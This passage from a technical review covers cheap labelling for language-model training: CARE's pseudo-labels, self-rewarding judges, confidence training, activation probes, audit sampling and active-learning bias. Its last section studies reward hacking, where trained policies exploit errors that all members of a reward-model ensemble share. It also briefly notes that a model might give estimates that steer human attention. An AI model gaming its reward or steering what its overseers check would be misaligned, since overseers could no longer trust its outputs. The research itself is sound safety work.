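If none of the eight responses is correct, the verified answer gives them all a reward of zero, so using it removes a misleading signal but adds no new one. If at least one response is correct, using the verified answer also reinforces a good solution. In the simplest case the paper analyses, the cosine of the angle between the pseudo-label's training update and the verified answer's is 1 − gap²/16. A gap of 5.28 gives a cosine of about −0.75, so the pseudo-label pushes the policy in nearly the opposite direction to the verified answer.

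In a test where the team knew all the answers, correcting the wrong votes with the largest gaps gave the best results. Correcting wrong votes chosen at random, by entropy, or by response probability still ended in collapse.

Calculating the gap requires the answer that the developer is deciding whether to buy. The team's method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it. For each batch of 64 questions, it works as follows:

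1. The policy writes eight responses to each question, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. A reliability classifier estimates the probability that each pseudo-label is right. Its inputs include the policy's hidden states, the lengths of the responses and the way the answers are spread.
3. The quarter of the questions with the highest probabilities keep their pseudo-labels, which count for less in training the lower the probability is. (For the smallest model, the share is a tenth.)
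4. For the other questions, a second classifier predicts how many of the minority responses are right, which gives an expected gap. The questions with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch, get verified answers.
5. The remaining 55% of the batch is dropped.
6. The policy trains on the verified answers and the trusted pseudo-labels. The verified answers then also train both classifiers.

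The table shows the average score on six maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen 3. Each method in the middle four rows had verified answers for 20% of the questions.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Majority vote only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| Random choice | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| Highest entropy | 22.53 | 31.54 | 36.88 |
| Largest true gap | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
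| CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| Verified answers for everything | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, CARE scored 8.13 points higher than random choice and came within a point of the score from training on every verified answer. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell about four points short of training on every verified answer.

CARE also beat the rule that used the true gap, although its classifiers could only approximate that gap. It did so because the competing methods all used the majority vote as a pseudo-label for the other 80% of the questions, even when the vote was wrong, while CARE dropped more than half of the batch. When the team removed the pseudo-labels from the competing methods, all of them improved, and CARE then beat most of them instead of all. So the eight-point lead comes more from discarding bad pseudo-labels than from choosing better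 questions. Choosing better questions still helped, since scores fell when the team replaced the second classifier with random selection among the questions that the first had marked as unreliable.

The classifiers added little computation. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took 22.17 hours with CARE and 20.48 hours with random choice. The 20% labeling limit applies to each batch, and training went through the 17,398 problems twice, so the share of distinct problems labeled could have been between 20% and 40%.

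These labels are all verified answers to problems with one right solution, so they don't depend on opinion. A preference label that contradicts a reward model might correct a mistake, or it might record the view of one annotator in three. A classifier trained on preference labels would learn to expect errors in both cases. Preference data also has no count of correct responses, which is needed to calculate a gap. Wang and colleagues didn't test preferences, or models larger than 8 billion parameters. They also didn't compare CARE with CoAct, which looks for confident mistakes in maths by their distance from verified questions, without training a classifier.

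### Teaching a model to judge answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained an estimator on human preferences. In their method, a language model scores its own answers from 0 to 5, and DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer.

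A fine-tuned version of the model wrote the evaluation examples, each with a short justification and a score for one answer. The answers came from an existing dataset in which people had ranked several answers to the same prompt. The team kept only the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, so it needed no new labelling to make training examples for the judge.

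Training on the evaluation examples raised the model's agreement with people on pairs of answers from 65.1% to 78.7%. Other measures improved much less: the share of prompts for which the model ranked all the answers correctly rose from 10.1% to 13.1%, and its rank correlation with people rose from 0.253 to 0.279. Fewer ties probably account for much of the difference between these gains. Before this training, the model tended to give many answers the same score, and the team had removed some of the evaluation examples with the most common score.

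Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the evaluation examples. The model didn't always follow the scoring format, and when it did, most of its scores were 4. From the same number of new prompts, it produced only 541 usable comparisons in the first round and 429 in the second, while the trained judge produced 3,964 and 6,942. The policies still improved, but they fell further behind the others with each round. Human rankings therefore made the loop much more productive.

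The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. With a prompt that described the five scores as separate quality levels, the model agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs before it had seen any evaluation examples. With a prompt that awarded one point for each of five qualities, it agreed with them on 65.1%. A developer should therefore try several prompts before buying labels to train a judge.

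After the judge was trained on human rankings, two rounds of self-training raised agreement further, to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The trained judge replaced human labellers in these experiments and didn't choose questions for them. It may also help choose questions, since a judge that gives nearly every answer a 4 can't rank comparisons by how close they are.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

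Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether their own answers were correct. They used six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and about 20,000 graded answers from 16 question-answering datasets. The main test was a version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with the multiple-choice options removed so that the models had to write their answers.

The paper compares three estimators. The first is a small network trained on the model's frozen features. The second also trains low-rank adapters, which let the features themselves change. The third uses adapters and asks the model in words whether the answer is correct, taking the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The third worked best. The network on frozen features beat the untrained estimates when the model chose from a list of answers, but it did poorly when the model wrote its own.

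Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and it worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 20,000. The gains from extra examples were small after about 5,000. Using a more capable model did little to improve untrained estimates. Among models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, even the best untrained estimate was far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the weakest fine-tuned model. A penalty that kept each model's predictions close to its original ones improved calibration, reducing the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 29.9 percentage points to 10.8.

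The estimates carried over to subjects that were rare in the training data, but an experiment with programming problems showed a limit. The training data contained no code. Ranking here means the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Problems solved | Ranking, untrained | Ranking, trained | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, trained |
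|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 3.2% | 56.9% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 27.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Instruct, 7B | 21.0% | 47.1% | 70.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |

Training improved the ranking for all three models but made calibration slightly worse for two of them. There were only 62 problems, and Llama 2 solved two, so its ranking figures are based on very few correct answers. Even so, the results suggest that training on other subjects could help a developer rank items for people to label. They also suggest that a developer who lets the model label everything above a confidence of 0.9 could not rely on that threshold in a new subject.

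Such an estimator learns, in part, which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades but replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The estimator trained on this data did about as well as the network on frozen features, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. The grades came from GPT-3.5. On a sample of five subjects, a model's accuracy under GPT-3.5's grades differed from its accuracy under human grades by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

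Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with each answer, and the reward becomes

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.95 earns 0.24. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

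Unlike the logarithmic loss used for reward models, the squared penalty doesn't give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, the same 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average even if the model stated its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward avoids this problem, as does any similar reward with a suitable limit on the penalty.

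They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on 15,000 maths problems. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer some of the HotpotQA questions. The table shows how well different estimates worked on new questions of the same kind. The answer probability is the average probability of the tokens in the final answer.

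| Estimate | Trained to predict errors | Ranking, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Ranking, maths | Calibration error, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after ordinary training | No | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Answer probability | No | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe on internal features | Yes | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Separate 7B classifier | Yes | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
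| RLCR | Yes | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

RLCR barely changed accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without such an analysis.

The benefit shrank on unfamiliar tasks. On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, lower than the separate classifier's 0.24 and the ordinary model's 0.46. An average error of 21 percentage points is still large. RLCR also doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The same reward could in principle train a judge to state how likely a person is to agree with its choice between two answers, but Damani and colleagues tested only questions with right answers.

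### Probes trained on a few hundred preferences

Another approach takes less compute. It predicts preferences from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) took the activations at the last token of each answer, from layers just past the middle of the network. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate answers people chose from those they rejected. Training took less than a minute with 500 labelled pairs.

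The probes picked the preferred answer in 57% to 62% of pairs from Anthropic's human comparisons. Models given written instructions for judging, without training, did no better than chance on this data, including one with 14 billion parameters. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports similar accuracy for a linear probe on another model, about 61% on 8,000 new pairs from the same dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif consider their probes close to the human limit because annotators agree on only 63% of such comparisons. However, the ceiling given earlier for a model is about 76%, which leaves room for improvement.

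They used the probe to label 50,000 pairs, trained a policy on those pseudo-labels with DPO, and compared it with a policy trained directly on human labels. The probe always had 500 labels, while the other policy had between 500 and 5,000. These are the results for the largest model, with another language model as the judge.

| Human labels used for direct training | Probe-trained policy wins | Directly trained policy wins | Ties |
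|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.0% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| 1,000 | 47.4% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| 2,500 | 35.4% | 56.4% | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 36.2% | 57.4% | 6.4% |

When each method had 500 labels, the probe-trained policy did better than the directly trained one for four of the five models, though by only 0.4 points for one of them. Direct training overtook it between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for most models, and before 1,000 for one. For this purpose, one label used to train a probe was worth between two and five used to train the largest policy directly. The advantage is greatest for developers who can get only a few hundred labels, and it requires a large supply of unlabelled pairs.

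Galatolo and Beloucif also studied PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. When they grouped its conversations by location and age, the chosen and rejected answers were clearly separated in the activations of a pretrained model. The separation was much weaker or absent in the version that the model's developers had already tuned on mainstream preferences. A developer working with an unusual group of users should therefore try the probe on the pretrained model as well.

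### Labels for the estimator or for the reward model

At $1.30 per human label, Kapoor and colleagues' figure of 1,000 graded examples puts the cost of the second layer at roughly $1,300. Those 1,000 labels are 0.5% of the 200,000 comparisons in Asghari and colleagues' conventional baseline, but twice the entire budget in the main probe experiments.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how many labels the trained estimate then saves. If the estimator takes E labels and reduces the N labels that the reward model would otherwise need by a share s, it pays for itself when

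s × N > E

If training the estimator takes E = 1,000 labels and reduces the labels needed for the reward model by 10% compared with an untrained estimate, the whole process uses fewer labels only if training the reward model would otherwise take more than 10,000. With a 2% reduction, it would have to take more than 50,000.

The estimator needs almost no extra labels if it trains on the same ones as the main model, as it does in the loss prediction module, CARE and RLCR. This works best when the estimator learns from an error that the main model made before training on the label. In CARE, for example, the policy writes its responses before the verified answer arrives. However, CARE buys answers only for questions whose pseudo-labels its reliability classifier rejects, so the classifier gets no feedback on the pseudo-labels it wrongly accepts.

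A trained estimator also goes out of date, since it has learned the mistakes of a model that keeps changing. Llama 2's preference data came in 14 stages, so collecting 1,000 new labels for the estimator at each stage would have required 14,000 in total. Kapoor and colleagues point out that correctness labels change during training, because the model may now correctly answer a question it used to get wrong. CARE deals with this by updating its classifiers after every batch, using about 13 new labels and 16 older ones drawn from the latest 2,048, which go back about 160 batches. With RLCR, the stated confidence changes along with the policy, which Damani and colleagues suggest may be one reason it carries over better to new tasks.

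An estimator that is separate from the policy might stay useful through several policy updates. Kapoor and colleagues found that a Mistral model could learn to predict Llama 2's errors better than Llama 2 could predict its own, so an estimator doesn't have to share the policy's weights. They tested this on fixed models, though, not on a policy in training.

Untrained estimates have been enough in several cases. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* got its tenfold saving, the largest reported for language models, by using disagreement within an ensemble trained on ordinary comparisons and not on its own errors. Entropy came within half a point of the learned loss on image classification. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) cites experiments on reasoning tasks in which a model's raw log-probabilities worked better as a reward than complex trained reward models. In the HotpotQA results above, the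 untrained answer probability ranked answers better than any trained estimate, with a score of 0.72.

The answer probability in that last result had a calibration error of 0.36, so a developer could use it to decide which answers to check first, but not to estimate how many of the rest were right. Choosing queries requires only a good ranking, but trusting pseudo-labels above a threshold requires accurate probabilities, and the trained estimates were far better calibrated. The ranking can also fail without training, as it did on maths, where the answer probability scored 0.52. The claim that built-in estimates need a second layer is therefore too strong for choosing queries, but better supported for deciding which labels a model may supply itself.

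Much of the evidence for the second layer doesn't involve human preferences. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade the answers, and CARE and RLCR used the reference answers to exam-style questions. Only the self-rewarding models and the activation probes learned from people's choices between answers, and both supplied labels instead of selecting questions for people to label. It might also be enough to reuse a second layer trained on other people's preferences. *RewardUQ* found that starting from a model already trained on such preferences mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method.

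None of these studies divides one budget of human preference labels between the two uses and measures the result. Galatolo and Beloucif come closest. They used the same 500 labels to train either a probe or a policy, but their probe labelled the remaining pairs itself and did not choose any for people to label. Oh and colleagues gave active and random selection the same label budget, but their estimate was not separately trained. A direct test would give two teams the same number of human labels. One team would use them all on comparisons chosen by an untrained estimate, and the other would set aside a share to train the estimator first. Repeating the test with different shares, and with labels that serve both purposes, would show what share of a budget should go to training the estimator.

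## When the estimate is wrong: missed errors, biased samples and noisy answers

Even a well-trained estimator is sometimes wrong. Its mistakes do more harm than ordinary prediction errors because they affect which items people never look at and which answers go into the training data.

### Errors the model is sure about

Suppose a model labels 10,000 items, 9,500 with high confidence and 500 with low confidence. People then label all 500 low-confidence items correctly.

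| Items | Number | Share wrong | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 9,500 | 4% | 380 | 380 |
| Unsure | 500 | 40% | 200 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.8% | 580 | 380 |

The estimate is good because a low-confidence item is ten times as likely to be wrong as a high-confidence one. Yet almost two thirds of the errors remain, because the high-confidence group is so large, and the developer cannot know that 380 errors are left. If the model trains on those labels, the errors can multiply, as they did in the collapse under majority-vote labels.

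The usual remedy is an audit sample, in which humans label randomly chosen items regardless of the model's estimates. An audit of 200 sure items would find about eight errors. That gives an error rate of about 4%, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, or between 120 and 640 errors in the whole sure group. Labelling 200 unsure items instead would correct about 80 errors, so the audit is useful only for estimating the error rate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

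An audit can also miss a rare problem. If the model is wrong about every item of one unusual kind, and that kind makes up 1% of the sure group, a sample of 200 will contain two such items on average, but about 13% of the time it will contain none.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use a random sample to decide how much the model may label:

1. The developer sets a limit on the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, and a probability of staying within it.
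2. Experts label a random sample of items.
3. For each possible uncertainty threshold, the method calculates an upper bound on the errors that would remain if the model labelled everything below it.
4. Experts label every item at or above the lowest threshold whose bound exceeds the limit.

In the example, letting the model label all the sure items would leave 3.8% of the dataset wrong, which is within the 5% limit. But at the required 95% probability, a random sample of 200 would typically give an upper bound of about 6.0%, so experts would have to label some of the sure items too. Bringing the bound down to 5% would take about 700 random labels.

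The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the uncertainty scores. Bad scores only increase the number of items experts have to label. Most of the selection methods described earlier lack this protection. A model with aims of its own might give estimates that steer human attention, and methods that trust the estimates assume it won't.

The limit applies to the dataset as a whole, so the remaining errors may all fall on one topic or one group of users. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group of items, and always right but unsure on another. Nearly all the expert labels would then go to the second group, which has no errors to correct. They suggest labeling a small sample first and adjusting the scores separately within each group, but this works only for groups that someone has identified.

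*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) controls the share of errors among the model's labels that it accepts. People label a small random sample, and the method picks out the items the model got wrong. For each new label from the model, it calculates the share of those mistakes on which the model was more confident. A small share is evidence that the new label is right. On hard maths problems with a target of 5%, 4.72% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.32% for a competing method. On another set of maths problems, it accepted 95% of the correct labels, while the best alternative accepted 43%.

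This guarantee holds on average over many samples, so a single run can exceed the target. It also requires the labelled sample and the new items to come from the same source. In RLHF, the policy's answers change as it trains, so a developer would need a new labelled sample after each substantial update.

### Accuracy measured on selected labels

In the example, people who label the 500 unsure items find that the model got 40% of them wrong. A developer who used those labels as a test set would estimate the model's accuracy at 60%, when it is really 94.2%. Progress would also be hard to see, because the rule keeps selecting whatever is still difficult. The error rate on selected items can therefore stay high while the overall error rate falls.

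Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the size of this bias and how to remove it. They also looked at the 15 most-cited papers that built on a well-known active learning method for images, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

Their correction uses the 1/probability weights described earlier, so items with a higher chance of selection count for less, and it adjusts for the pool shrinking as people label it. It also requires every item to have some chance of selection. If only the unsure items can be selected, the weighted estimate settles at 2.0%, because it divides the 200 errors found by all 10,000 items and misses the other 380. That is far too low, while the raw figure of 40% is far too high. Adding the audit brings the estimate to the correct 5.8%, since 95% of the items have an error rate of about 4% and 5%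 have a rate of 40%.

Most acquisition rules take the highest-scoring items. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adapting these rules by sometimes picking an item at random, or by turning the scores into probabilities so that high-scoring items are likely but not certain to be selected.

If each sampled loss is weighted to correct for its item's chance of being picked, a good loss estimate lets a developer test a model with fewer labels. Suppose three items have losses of 1, 2 and 7, which average 3.33. If the developer picks one item with probability proportional to its loss, the third has a probability of 0.7. Its weighted loss is 7 / (3 × 0.7), or 3.33, and the other two items give the same result. A perfect loss estimate would therefore measure the average loss exactly with a single label. Real estimates are imperfect, but the example shows that, with this weighting, the most useful items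 for measuring a model's loss are the ones it is likely to get wrong.

Using the same weights in training does not always help. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights helped when they fitted a straight line to data, but not when they trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. The networks did about as well or slightly worse with the weights. Without them, two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its loss on them look too low, while selecting hard examples makes the loss look too high. The weights remove only the second bias, so the loss still looks too low.

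These networks had roughly 80,000 parameters, and nobody in the study labelled preferences. The paper's rule of thumb is that the weights are more likely to help training when a model overfits less, so a developer would have to test them on a reward model. For evaluation, the advice is to use the weights, because they take almost no computation and usually help.

### Questions that people answer unreliably

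The example so far assumes that human labels are always right. Suppose instead that people mislabel 15% of the unsure items, which are probably the hardest. Labelling all 500 then leaves 75 errors, down from 200. If people mislabel 40% of them, 200 errors remain and labelling brings no improvement.

Noise in the human labels also distorts the audit. If each item has two possible labels, and the model and the labellers are each independently wrong on 4% of the sure items, they will disagree on 7.7% of them. The audit would then overstate the model's error rate by almost a factor of two. The distortion could be much larger for chatbot preferences, given the 63% agreement between annotators mentioned earlier. Disagreements about those preferences may also reflect taste rather than a mistake by either side.

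*RewardUQ* lists several reward models that predict a variance as well as an average reward, so the predicted noise can differ from one answer to the next. An acquisition rule could use this variance to avoid questions that people answer almost at random. But those questions may also be the ones on which groups of users want different things, and a developer who skips them won't learn about those differences.

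Another remedy is to choose who answers. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a common model of annotator reliability, which multiplies the reward difference m in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number b for each person:

P(picks the better answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·m))

With b = 0 the person chooses at random, and larger values make the choice follow the reward more closely. The information one label gives about m is b²p(1 − p), where p is this probability. The table compares a careful annotator (b = 1) with a less reliable one (b = 0.5).

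| Reward difference | Careful: picks better answer | Less reliable: picks better answer | Careful: information | Less reliable: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% | 0.090 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 0.018 | 0.026 |

On close pairs, one label from the careful annotator is as informative as four from the other. On very clear pairs, the other annotator's labels are more informative, because the careful annotator's choice is so predictable that it shows little about the size of the difference. Uncertainty sampling selects close pairs, so its selections should go to the most reliable annotators. The calculation assumes that the developer already knows each annotator's b.

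Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the annotator whose answer is expected to give the most information, and one that chooses the conversation and the annotator together by D-optimal design. They point out that many of these methods assume each annotator is equally reliable on all topics, although someone may judge code well and medical advice badly.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate each person's reliability as the labels come in. Their agent receives a reward from its environment, and people also judge whether particular actions were right or wrong. After each episode, the agent requests feedback on the actions it is most uncertain about. The algorithm then alternates between estimating the best actions, given how reliable each person seems, and updating its estimates of reliability based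 on which actions seem best.

If a person is correct with probability C, each "right" label they give an action multiplies its weight by C/(1 − C). The factor is 9 for someone who is correct 90% of the time and 1.5 for someone who is correct 60% of the time. At 20% it is 0.25, so the algorithm treats that person's approval as evidence against the action.

In preliminary results, feedback on uncertain actions sped up learning in most of the tasks, which were three simple games and a simulator of blood glucose control for people with type 1 diabetes. The method also beat the baselines on glucose control. However, the feedback came from simulated trainers, and the method weights their answers but does not choose which trainer to ask.

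These tasks have a best action, so Erskine and colleagues can treat consistent disagreement with the consensus as unreliability. With preferences, the same calculation would give little weight to careful people with minority tastes, and a rule that chose annotators by reliability would stop asking them. Liu and colleagues argue that developers first have to decide what to estimate, such as an average preference or separate preferences for different groups.

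### Answers that the estimates were never tested on

An estimate may work well on the answers that people labelled and still fail once training begins, because the policy learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. This process, called reward over-optimization or reward hacking, moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the human comparisons.

An ensemble seems to offer protection, since its members may disagree about an answer that only some of them overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this misses. They split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. With J judges whose errors are otherwise independent,

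error variance of the average score = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

Here are three panels of five judges.

| Shared variance | Own variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average score is most accurate for the panel that disagrees most and least accurate for the panel in perfect agreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect the shared error from the scores alone. If all the judges overrate an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if they had correctly rated an answer that was one point better, so finding the error requires information from outside the panel.

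Searching over more answers makes the problem worse. Under the paper's assumptions, picking the highest-scoring of K answers can inflate the selected score by up to √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the average's error, which is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 answers and 3.7 for 1,000.

In one test, five judges scored answers to school maths problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a model of 360 million parameters. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10%. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and inflated the scores of the selected answers less. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between judges raised the share of problems with a correct pick from 10.0% to 10.8%, a difference of one problem.

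The test covered one task and a weak model that solved 3% of the problems in a single attempt. It selected among finished answers and did not train a policy. A pilot that trained policies with DPO on pairs chosen by disagreement was too small to show whether the method helped.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large a penalty for uncertainty should be. They imagine an opponent who can shift the ensemble's scores downwards at a cost set by β, which they also use for the penalty on drifting from the reference model. The resulting reward is

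cautious reward = −β ln(average of exp(−r/β))

This is the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus variance/(2β). For example, suppose four members of an ensemble score an answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at −2, for an average of 1.2.

| β | Cautious reward | Bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
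| 1 | −0.46 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −14.80 |

An answer that all five members score at 0.5 keeps that reward at every β, so its reward rises above the disputed answer's as β falls. At β = 0.1, the bell-curve formula gives a reward far below the lowest score from any member. Hahami and colleagues point out this weakness but still recommend the formula for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to infer from a few scores. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. They report no experiments, and they make clear that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty.

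*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies similar caution to DPO by using the worst case over an ensemble of implicit rewards.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more caution at an earlier training stage can lead to more reward hacking later. They trained three policies by DPO with different values of β, where a higher value is supposed to keep the policy closer to its reference model, and then trained each policy further against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, and so did the disagreement within the ensemble. This is weak evidence, because three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The paper also misinterprets the gap between the ensemble's score and true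 performance. It defines the gap as the score minus true performance and reports that it was mostly negative, which means the ensemble usually underestimated performance, but it describes this as overestimation.

The older experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues remain more informative, since they trained policies against ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. Summaries chosen from several candidates by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, and those chosen by an ensemble did so 90% of the time. But the trained policies still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers.

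Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that dropout and epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used an epistemic neural network to achieve its tenfold saving. Its system collects labels on the current policy's answers after every 64 prompts, which can correct such errors. However, it selects pairs by disagreement, so if every member prefers lists, it is unlikely to select a pair that compares a list with plain prose.

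Developers can find shared errors by auditing random pairs of answers from the current policy after each round of training. Some pairs should include an answer from an earlier policy, because if the current policy always writes lists, comparing two of its answers can't show whether people prefer lists. Auditing 200 pairs in each of 14 rounds, the number of stages in Llama 2's data collection, would take 2,800 labels and cost about $3,600 at $1.30 per label.

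An audit of that size would catch only large changes. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about seven percentage points, so a policy could get slightly worse every round without any single audit showing it. Stronger assurance takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on how much their judges overrated the selected answers, using 80 pairs of maths answers checked against the correct results. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.
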